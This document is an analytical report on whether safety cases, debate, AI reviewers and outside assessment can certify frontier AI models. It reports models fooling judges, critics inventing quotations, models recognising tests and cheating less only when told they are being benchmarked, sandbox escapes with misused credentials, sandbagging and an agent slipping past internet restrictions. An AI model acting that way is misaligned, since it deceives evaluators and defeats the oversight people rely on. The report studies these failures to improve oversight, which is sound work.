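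The honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debaters split the claim into smaller ones. With three levels of splitting, this is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and 1/160,000 if ρ is 20, so the guaranteed reward barely separates a good argument from a bad one. This is awkward for safety cases because Assurance 2.0 favors steps in which the claim follows only if every sub-claim is true, and ρ grows with the number of sub-claims in such a step. The method would at least fail in the safer direction, by rejecting sound arguments rather than accepting false ones.

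An earlier version of the mathematical proof behind these guarantees was wrong. The original definition of stability, the property that ρ measures, did not support the main theorem, and three of the paper's authors found and corrected the error. The guarantees also depend on what the debaters learn to aim for. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives an example in which the judge can make many mistakes if the debaters only minimise their worst possible loss, but makes few if they minimise regret, which is how much worse they did than they could have done.

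### Experiments with weaker judges

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported the first widely cited success with AI debaters. Two models read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judges could not read the story but saw short quotations that a program had checked against it.

| Help available to the judge | AI judges correct | Human judges correct |
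|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One model arguing for an assigned answer | 54% | 78% |
| Two models debating | 76% | 88% |

When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, judges became more accurate, because persuasiveness gave more help to the side with the right answer. Making a single adviser more persuasive made judges less accurate. AI judges who could read the story were right about 92 per cent of the time, so debate only partly made up for not seeing the evidence. Assessors should still ask for the test logs if they can get them.

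Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the method to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate always beat a single adviser arguing for a randomly assigned answer. But when the judge could see everything the debaters could, it did little or no better with a debate than alone. In another version, a single adviser chose which answer to argue for, and the judge found it equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. The board member is in a similar position, because the company's staff also chose their own conclusion.

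More recent experiments help explain the mixed results. Elasky and colleagues had a stronger model solve programming problems or visual puzzles, a second copy of that model criticise the answer, and a weaker model judge whether the answer was right. Criticism helped in three of five pairings of models, where the judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often without rejecting many more right ones. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

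In the two pairings where criticism did not help, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked the answer much less often when they had a critique, and treated the critic's opinion as evidence. Elasky and colleagues suggest asking, before relying on a critic, whether it is better than the judge at spotting errors and whether the judge will check what it says. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a company could ask both questions with little effort.

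Two studies from October 2026 tested human judges. In one, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken general belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after people read a debate, but did not rise when a single model argued for one answer. A weighted vote among several people reached 65.3 per cent accuracy.

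The improvement is real, but 57.6 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues' statistical test does not support their claim that the benefit carried over to related questions. Among the AI judges, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, but that drop could be due to chance.

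In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) showed 369 people debates about detective stories in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

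The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. Liu and colleagues kept only the manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the tricks they tested were unusually likely to work. Only one side used them, whereas two trained debaters might both use them and partly cancel out the effect. The study does show that an opponent is not enough to protect a judge from rhetoric.

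### Training models to debate

The debaters' models stayed fixed in all these experiments. The original proposal was to train them on the judge's verdicts, which is a harder test because a model can learn what fools the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, with a smaller model as the judge. It compared training with and without a critic that was rewarded when the judge rejected the answer.

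Without the critic, the model learned to manipulate the judge. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its answers contained remarks written to look like the judge's own. The judge approved more answers while fewer were correct. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without the critic and 77.3 per cent when the researchers trained it on the correct answers.

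Accuracy rose by two percentage points and, more importantly, did not collapse afterwards. But the critic learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until the researchers limited the critiques' length. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations, which the judge often accepted. A rebuttal from the first model partly offset this. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will usually learn to mislead the judge unless its designers restrict it.

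### Tasks with an answer key

The researchers could count the judges' mistakes because all these tasks had known answers. Safety claims often have no known answer to score reviewers against. One example is the claim that a model "could not cause severe harm".

In the training experiment, the judge's growing approval looked like success to anyone who could not see the correct answers. A company that trained a model to write convincing safety arguments could see the same rising scores and be unable to tell whether the arguments were getting better or only more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues consider the most important open question to be whether their results carry over to such tasks. They expect that telling sound reasoning from reasoning that only sounds plausible will be much harder for an AI judge when the question has no definite answer.

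AI assistants can fill some gaps in reviewers' competence but not others. They can explain a technical term to a board member or read 10,000 pages of logs for an assessor with only four days. But if nobody knows how well results on practice networks predict attacks on real ones, two models debating the question may be unable to answer it either, and the judge will learn only which model argued better.

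### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a company would have to show before it could rely on debate to make a model safe. Its example is a somewhat superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends out a research paper, and then the company resets the data centre. The main worry is that the agent will sabotage the research, for instance by reporting false results. The company uses debate to train the agent to give correct answers. The safety case makes four main claims.

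| Claim | Evidence it needs | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to debate well | A proof that good play needs only realistic computing power; signs that further training brings little improvement; evidence that the agent is not avoiding winning strategies | A reliable way to detect strategies that the agent deliberately avoids |
| An agent that debates well is mostly correct | A proof that one debate gives the same answer as exploring every argument; trials of human judges; evidence that the model imitating them is accurate | Evidence that small errors will not change the conclusion; a way to limit people's systematic mistakes |
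| Its error rate stays low in use | Records showing that the company keeps training it on its new work, often enough | A method for uses in which one error could be disastrous |
| A few errors cannot cause unacceptable harm | An analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take; evidence that separate runs cannot coordinate | Full arguments for threats other than research sabotage |

The first gap resembles sandbagging, but it occurs during training. If a model hides a winning argument from people by never trying it, training cannot reward that argument. Buhl and colleagues call this a major gap and list several ideas for closing it, none of them established.

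The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions sabotage would take. If the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and 1 per cent are bad, that is about ten bad actions. The company has a good margin if sabotage would take 50, provided that estimate is right, but no margin if a single false result would be enough. The CrowdStrike failure took only one faulty update, so an agent that writes widely used security software would not fit this safety case. Buhl and colleagues accept that the safety case covers only low-stakes uses and probably would not suit the most dangerous superhuman systems.

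They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. The later training results give the second claim some support, since debate kept a judge more reliable, but only in mathematics. The sketch has an advantage over most AI safety cases because it argues from how the company trains the model. This partly answers the complaint from Feakins and colleagues that such cases try to justify a system only after its developers have finished it.

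### AI systems that write and review safety cases

An assistant could also work on the safety case itself. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes several projects that used GPT-4 and related models to write safety cases or suggest defeaters, but reports that none of the existing methods used such models to automate the review. That work therefore provides little evidence of how many flaws an AI reviewer would find.

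Even the objections that models write are hard to judge. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which two safety experts rated AI-written objections, called defeaters, by hand and apparently agreed only weakly about their quality. The paper proposes a program to rate them instead, and tries it on safety cases for a car's adaptive cruise control and for the Large Hadron Collider. Consistent ratings would save time, but if experts disagree about what makes a good objection, it is unclear what standard the program should follow.

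A better test would be to plant known flaws in some safety cases and count the flaws the AI reviewer finds and its false alarms. If a reviewer finds 16 of 20 planted flaws and also raises 60 wrong objections, it has found 80 per cent of the flaws, but only about one in five of its objections is sound, so a board without specialists could not use its list. The 45 fallacies that Greenwell, Knight and colleagues marked in real safety arguments would be a useful starting point, although a model may have seen that paper in training. The test also would not measure how well a reviewer finds the kinds of mistake that nobody thought to plant.

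### Who certifies the assistant

A board that relies on an AI assistant to judge a safety case also needs someone to judge the assistant. The debate-based safety case has the same problem because people are too slow to judge every debate during training, so another model predicts what they would decide. That model might deliberately misreport human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the agent. To rule this out, Buhl and colleagues suggest testing whether the judge model is capable of such deception. This is an inability argument, the same kind that outside reviewers found weakly supported in Google DeepMind's case. Buhl and colleagues say it is an open question whether the argument would work for a sufficiently capable judge model.

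A company could instead choose an older, weaker judge that is clearly incapable of scheming. But in the mathematics experiment, the model learned to fool weaker judges sooner. There may be no model that is weak enough to trust but still strong enough to judge well.

Reviewers can avoid part of the problem by asking the assistant for things they can check. If it claims that a test log contradicts page 12 of the report, the board member can open both. If it claims that a program fails on a certain input, an engineer can run the program, and if it provides a formal proof, a proof checker can check it. The assistant's honesty doesn't matter in these cases. But if it claims that it read everything and found no problems, the board member has nothing to check and has to trust it. An uncertified assistant is therefore much more useful for finding reasons to refuse approval than for giving reasons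 to grant it.

### Shared errors and self-preference

A board that asks models from several companies to review a case has reason to be cautious about relying on their agreement, because the models may make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared a specialised judging model called Jev with three general models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. On 83 questions that Jev had answered confidently and wrongly, the combined verdict of the other three repeated the wrong answer 82 times. The researchers chose these questions because Jev had failed on them, and some of the official answers may themselves be wrong, so the result does not show how often models agree on errors in general. It does suggest that three more AI opinions may add very little on the questions where a reviewer most needs them.

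The problem may be worse when the assistant and the system under review are closely related. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training data. Their critic was also the same model as the one it criticised. If a model has never learned about a kind of attack, a copy of it will probably not flag a safety case that leaves that attack out.

Models can also favour their own work. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zheng and others that found strong AI judges agreed with human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time, but tended to prefer longer answers and answers they had written themselves. If the same model drafts a safety case and then reviews it, a good rating may partly reflect the model's preference for its own work. Removing the author's name might not help, because the model may still favour its own style.

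A board can ask which model helped to write the case and which reviewed it. If the same model did both, the board can ask for another review by an unrelated model. Human reviewers should spend some of their time on the points that both models passed without comment, because neither model would have flagged an error they share.

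## Whether the conditions for certification hold for AI evaluations

Nuclear and aviation authorities can approve designs they have not fully checked because certain conditions mostly hold in those industries. Anyone who wants AI companies to adopt safety cases, outside assessors and layered sign-off is assuming that the same conditions hold for AI evaluations, or soon could. There are six of them:

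1. Somebody competent exists whose judgement the approver can borrow.
2. Tests represent real use.
3. The system does not change its behaviour because someone is assessing it.
4. Different reviewers make largely separate errors.
5. Small failures teach lessons before a catastrophe happens.
6. A reviewer can refuse, and others will obey.

None of these conditions holds perfectly even for aircraft and reactors, but an approver can sometimes make up for a weak one. The Sizewell B inspectors did so by relying partly on a second protection system that used no software. For AI, it matters how badly each condition fails and whether anything can make up for it.

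### Borrowing an expert's judgement

The engineers who approve aircraft designs on the FAA's behalf are usually very experienced, and the aircraft they approved have been safe, which is evidence that their judgement is good. Regulators themselves know least where the technology is new, as it was with the 747-400's flight management system.

AI evaluation also has skilled people. Outsiders found important gaps in DeepMind's safety case, and a METR employee found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring that the company had missed. But finding a fault takes less knowledge than predicting what a model will do. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. She added that a system of several models has many more sources of variation than a single model.

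Experts also struggle to say when a model has crossed a danger threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds is that AI doubles the speed of its research. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 after judging that the model had not crossed this threshold. A day later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports that METR put the speed-up from a newer model at 1.88 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28. He thinks Mythos 5.2 had already met the threshold. He complains that such decisions come down to "vibes", although he thinks most of them have been good.

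A board can use METR's estimate, but it cannot determine from it which side of the threshold the company is on. The board will be better at judging narrower questions, such as whether the testers ran a test properly or whether an argument has a gap. Assessors could also publish predictions about each new model and record how they turn out, which would gradually give outsiders the track record that Goldman valued most.

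### How well tests match real use

When engineers test an aircraft engine by firing birds into it, they have to judge which impact would be worst, but they can later check that judgment against years of airline service. Reactor engineers know roughly which emergencies a protection system must handle. AI testers have no comparable list of situations to test, because customers may use a model for almost anything.

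One study measured the gap between tests and real use for a single kind of behaviour, respecting warnings. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes how Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested six models and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse on the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, though the test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

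Understating how often a model respects warnings is safer than overstating it, but a board cannot correct for the error by adding a fixed amount, because the gap between tests and real use varies from model to model. If a seventh model respected warnings in 50 per cent of test cases, adding the gaps measured so far would put its rate in real use anywhere from about 60 to 87 per cent.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. A board could therefore use the test to judge whether a new model is better than the last one, even if it learns little about how often either will misbehave. OpenAI also builds tests from real conversations, after removing identifying details, and has a second model simulate the replies of software tools. This makes the tasks more typical of real use, but a model may notice inconsistencies in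 the simulated replies and conclude that the situation is not real.

### Models that recognise a test

A pump works the same way on a test rig as in a reactor. Volkswagen's diesel cars were a rare exception among machines, because their software detected emissions tests and made the engines run more cleanly during them. Investigators exposed the software by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers had written it on purpose, whereas an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

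Evaluation awareness has quickly become common. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that in September 2025 this Anthropic model challenged the evaluator or refused to answer in roughly 13 per cent of cases, showing that it knew about the test. A few months later, Apollo Research said it could not properly evaluate the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6, partly because of the model's evaluation awareness, according to Igor Ivanov, who quotes Anthropic's report on the model. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within months.

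Hsu and Arnesen's study has the most detailed recent figures. In 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones, the six models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. These rates can't be combined with the 13 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 to show a trend, because the researchers used different tests and counted different signs of awareness. But OpenAI states that its models get better at spotting tests with each generation. The false alarms in real use also matter, since a model that mistakes a customer's work for a test may be less careful with it.

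Awareness of being tested does not always improve a model's behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen found that the effect depended on what the model thought the test was for. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time, compared with 22.8 per cent when they guessed it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material, perhaps because they took the warning itself for a trick. Infobae gives the overall success rate as 46.1 per cent.

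Other researchers have tried to change a model's awareness directly. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals that Sonnet 4.5 seemed to use to recognise tests, the model misbehaved more often in some cases, but it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Awareness therefore explained part of its improvement over them. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes similar experiments on written reasoning. Editing out a model's remarks about being tested had a clear but partial effect on its behaviour, and he could not fully explain why. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) added or removed such remarks in eight open-weight models and found only a limited effect.

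In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious way to cheat. The model cheated 34 per cent of the time, but only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57 per cent of the time without it and 53 per cent with it. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming task that had an accidental flaw. The experiment was small and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results tentative, but they suggest that a model can learn to avoid traps without becoming much more honest.

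### Whether developers can correct for awareness

These findings make improved test results harder to interpret. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by breaking out of its restricted environment. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 misused files or credentials outside that environment in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, expressed more suspicion of being tested than any other recent Claude model.

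A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model suspects a test in a share s of the scenarios and always behaves well when it does, and that it misbehaves at a rate r when it suspects nothing. Then

observed rate = (1 − s) × r, so r = observed rate / (1 − s)

With an observed rate of 3.1 per cent, r would be 15.5 per cent if s were 80 per cent, and 62 per cent if s were 95 per cent (both values of s are invented). To make this correction, a developer would have to know s quite precisely, including suspicions that the model never writes down. The developer would also need to know which way the model reacts, because OpenAI's six models did worse in the test than in real use.

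Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is a greater threat to inability arguments. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes the reasons Anthropic considered in its 2026 risk report. A model might hold back to avoid behaving dishonestly, even in a test of that ability. It might also do so to improve its chances of release or reduce monitoring, or because a person instructed it to do badly. Companies publish rates for voiced suspicion, but seldom for sandbagging. To measure sandbagging, a tester would have to know how well the model could have done if it had tried.

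More tests of the same kind do not solve this problem. Suppose the board member starts with even odds on whether the model can break into well-protected systems, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model with this ability would deliberately fail every test. However many tests the model fails, she should still think there is about a 9 per cent chance that it has the ability, because 0.1/(1 + 0.1) is about 0.09.

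Developers have some partial remedies. They can make tests more realistic, but OpenAI warns that an environment that seems real to one generation of models may seem obviously artificial to the next. They can monitor models in real work, as the investigators did with Volkswagen's cars, although monitors may miss some failures and the rarest may take a long time to appear. OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for misbehaviour, adjusting each attempt based on how the model responded to the previous one. These agents have found models that used other people's credentials and models that invented replacement records without telling the user. Such findings are good evidence of a problem whether or not the model knew it was being tested, but if a search finds nothing, the model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test.

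Models' awareness of being tested can also affect the evidence that a remedy works. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) cautions that the models' growing ability to recognise tests may have influenced the results of the anti-scheming training that Feakins and colleagues cite.

There are two reasons to worry less about a model plotting against its developers. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test reminds Sonnet 4.5 of its ethical principles, and found no sign that the model was trying to deceive anyone. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current AI systems are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of a very long-term goal. But test scores can still mislead a board about how often a model will misbehave in use, because an innocent motive can distort them as much as a sinister one.

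### Whether reviewers make separate errors

Nuclear and aviation practice also falls short here. The separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment often failed together, and Japan's second nuclear safety body relied on the same companies as the first. Because of this danger, Britain's nuclear regulator asks for checking methods that differ from the supplier's.

AI evaluators form a small community of a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to an estimate quoted by NPR. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with staff of AI companies, and that some people involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff. People who meet every week may come to share a view of which risks matter, even if each of them is honest.

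Evaluation awareness could also cause a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate reviews fail for the same reason. If a model recognises the kind of scenario that most evaluators build, three organisations could all wrongly report good behaviour. If they all use the same AI assistant to interpret the results, it could introduce another shared error.

The best remedy is to use different kinds of evidence, which OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research does to some extent. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess: that training did not encourage models to work against their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Records of training and internal use can reveal problems missed by tests that models can recognise as tests. But if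 the reasoning would not be detectable, a lack of recorded attempts is much weaker evidence that there were none. Apollo will therefore have separate sources of evidence for some of its conclusions but not all.

### The incidents of 2026 as operating experience

Downer argues that the aviation industry learns from accidents because manufacturers change their designs slowly, so a lesson from one crash usually still applies to the next aircraft. Nuclear operators have fewer accidents to learn from and more varied designs.

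AI companies had many failures to learn from in 2026. In July, OpenAI said it had taken an internal model offline because of how it behaved on long tasks. The same month, other OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face. In August, Altman said unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". By then OpenAI had paused training of Astra for two weeks, and Mowshowitz quotes a report that a larger training run remained on hold. In September, an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, and the company again paused training of its most capable models.

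OpenAI learned from some of this. It built tests from the failures on long tasks, and it reports that improving a model's performance on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This is probably the best evidence that companies can learn useful lessons from small AI failures. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI decided to train its frontier models without live internet access and extended its monitoring to most uses of them. Other companies can learn too. Anthropic cited recent disclosures about model behaviour in cybersecurity tests as a reason for greater uncertainty in its documentation for the 5.1 models.

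Critics doubt that the lessons address the underlying problem. A company can use failures to find that problem, or it can patch one symptom after another, which Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, compares to sitting on a time bomb. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a blog post written in an afternoon, counts at least three distinct failures in how OpenAI trained its models. In the first, training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings made GPT-4o flatter people excessively. Because the failures were distinct, they can support either side. OpenAI may have avoided repeating each mistake without learning how to prevent the next. The September incident was much less harmful than the July one, but in both a model went beyond the limits set for it.

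Learning is harder because models are replaced so quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 six weeks after Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 is dated 9 June, and Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 were both out by 10 November. Mowshowitz took the short gap between Astra and the planned GPT-6.1 Astra as a sign that releases had become too frequent. By comparison, Boeing took about 50 years to go from the first 737 to the MAX.

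An AI model gathers experience much faster than an aircraft. If customers gave a model ten million tasks in six weeks and nobody saw a serious failure, the rule for failure-free tests would put the probability of such a failure below about three in ten million per task, at 95 per cent confidence. But this bound would apply only to that model on similar tasks, and only if somebody would have noticed a failure. Its successor would need new evidence unless the company could show that the changes do not matter.

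Anthropic tries to show this by arguing mainly about what has changed since the last model. Mowshowitz likes this format and accepts the current conclusion, but fears the company will dismiss each small change and keep relying on old arguments after they stop being convincing. The Changed Product Rule had a similar weakness when the FAA approved the 737 MAX. Companies may also test a model less when a stronger one already exists. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic skipped some manual tests of that model because Mythos was more capable.

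Lessons about a company's safeguards should carry over to a new model better than lessons about how one model behaves. For example, a rule against live internet access during training still applies to the next model. The incidents of 2026 are therefore stronger evidence for claims about safeguards than for claims about what a new model will do.

### Refusing and being obeyed

Nuclear and aviation regulators have the legal power to refuse approval, but they do not always use it. The US Atomic Energy Commission ignored its own advisers' doubts about the reactor near Detroit, and FAA managers sometimes overruled the agency's specialists.

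The most forceful refusal in AI in 2026 came from the United States government. In June, it made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Officials acted after learning of a jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic obeyed, so a refusal can work even against a popular product. But the officials were reacting to a specific defect found after release. A safety case is supposed to let a reviewer stop a release because the evidence is not good enough.

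Outside assessors have much less power. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that assessors often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that companies can almost dictate terms to evaluators, and that only a legal requirement would change this.

Defenders of the present arrangements can point out that companies have stopped their own work, including the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, at some cost. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes OpenAI's proposal that developers across the industry show they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. Common rules would make it easier to refuse a release, because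 a company that held back a model would have less reason to fear that a rival would release a similar one. If the companies control the body, however, it may hesitate to refuse approval to any of them.

### Five views on borrowing these methods

Supporters of AI safety cases mostly value them for making reasoning explicit. Buhl and colleagues start from the view that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. Joshua Clymer expects most of the value to come from researchers thinking more clearly. Working on safety cases led him to notice that a problem too rare to appear in tests could still appear in use. This benefit hardly depends on the six conditions, since a company can learn a lot from writing a safety case that nobody can certify.

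Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that tests of an opaque model can ever be enough for critical uses. Engineers traditionally need an almost complete understanding of how a critical component behaves, which they consider infeasible for AI models in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). They would rather trust the model less and surround it with simpler systems that engineers can understand and check. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they argue for pursuing the safe use of AI instead of "safe AI". This approach works well for a factory robot with physical limits on its movement, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose model that writes software for thousands of customers, because a simple system cannot recognise every dangerous program.

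Greenblatt thinks companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases. He gives them less than a 20 per cent chance of success if they build AI that outperforms the best human experts within four years. By high assurance he means something like a risk of existential catastrophe below 0.25 per cent over the life of the company. Even if all the evidence about scheming looked favourable, he might still put the probability of scheming at around 3 per cent, and the company would then need further evidence that favoured safety by about 13 to one. These figures are his personal estimates. He also expects a company that paused until it had such a case to wait for years and fall behind its rivals, and he would not want the more responsible companies to do that. The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, so they do not refute him.

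David Robinson, who wants AI laboratories to run more like nuclear plants, objects to the AI industry's habit of fixing problems as they appear. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he expects this habit to fail once AI agents act on their own, and he calls for a new science of controlling them. That science matters because a nuclear plant's layers of safeguards depend on a good understanding of how reactors behave. More layers at an AI company would catch more human errors but would not show whether a model had sandbagged.

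OpenAI has called safety cases an aspiration and wants its adversarial searches for misbehaviour to become a core source of evidence for them. It concedes that evidence that justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next. This is reasonable for a company still developing the method, but an approver should not treat a document as a finished safety case just because it is called one.

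### Sorting the claims

Safety cases, outside assessment and layered sign-off can already certify claims that a competent outsider can check without the model's cooperation. For example, a company may claim that it ran its agreed tests on the version of the model it is about to release and reported every result. An assessor with access to the version records and test logs can confirm this, and a board can rely on the assessor's word much as it would rely on an auditor's.

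These structures can partly certify some other claims, such as that a new model exceeds its instructions less often than its predecessor when employees use it. Records of internal use are direct evidence about this, and tests can help if they rank the two models correctly. The approver should limit the approval to the tasks and period that the records cover, and let it lapse when the company changes the model. She should also record that monitors may have missed some failures.

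Approvers cannot yet certify that one of today's most capable models would be unable to break into well-protected computer systems without step-by-step guidance, regardless of who used it or what tools they gave it. To do so, they would need practice networks that represent real ones and good evidence that the model was trying to break in. METR could accept a broader claim about the weakness of Claude Opus 4 because that model's abilities were so limited that they left a margin for error. There is no such margin when a stronger model narrowly fails or may have chosen to fail.
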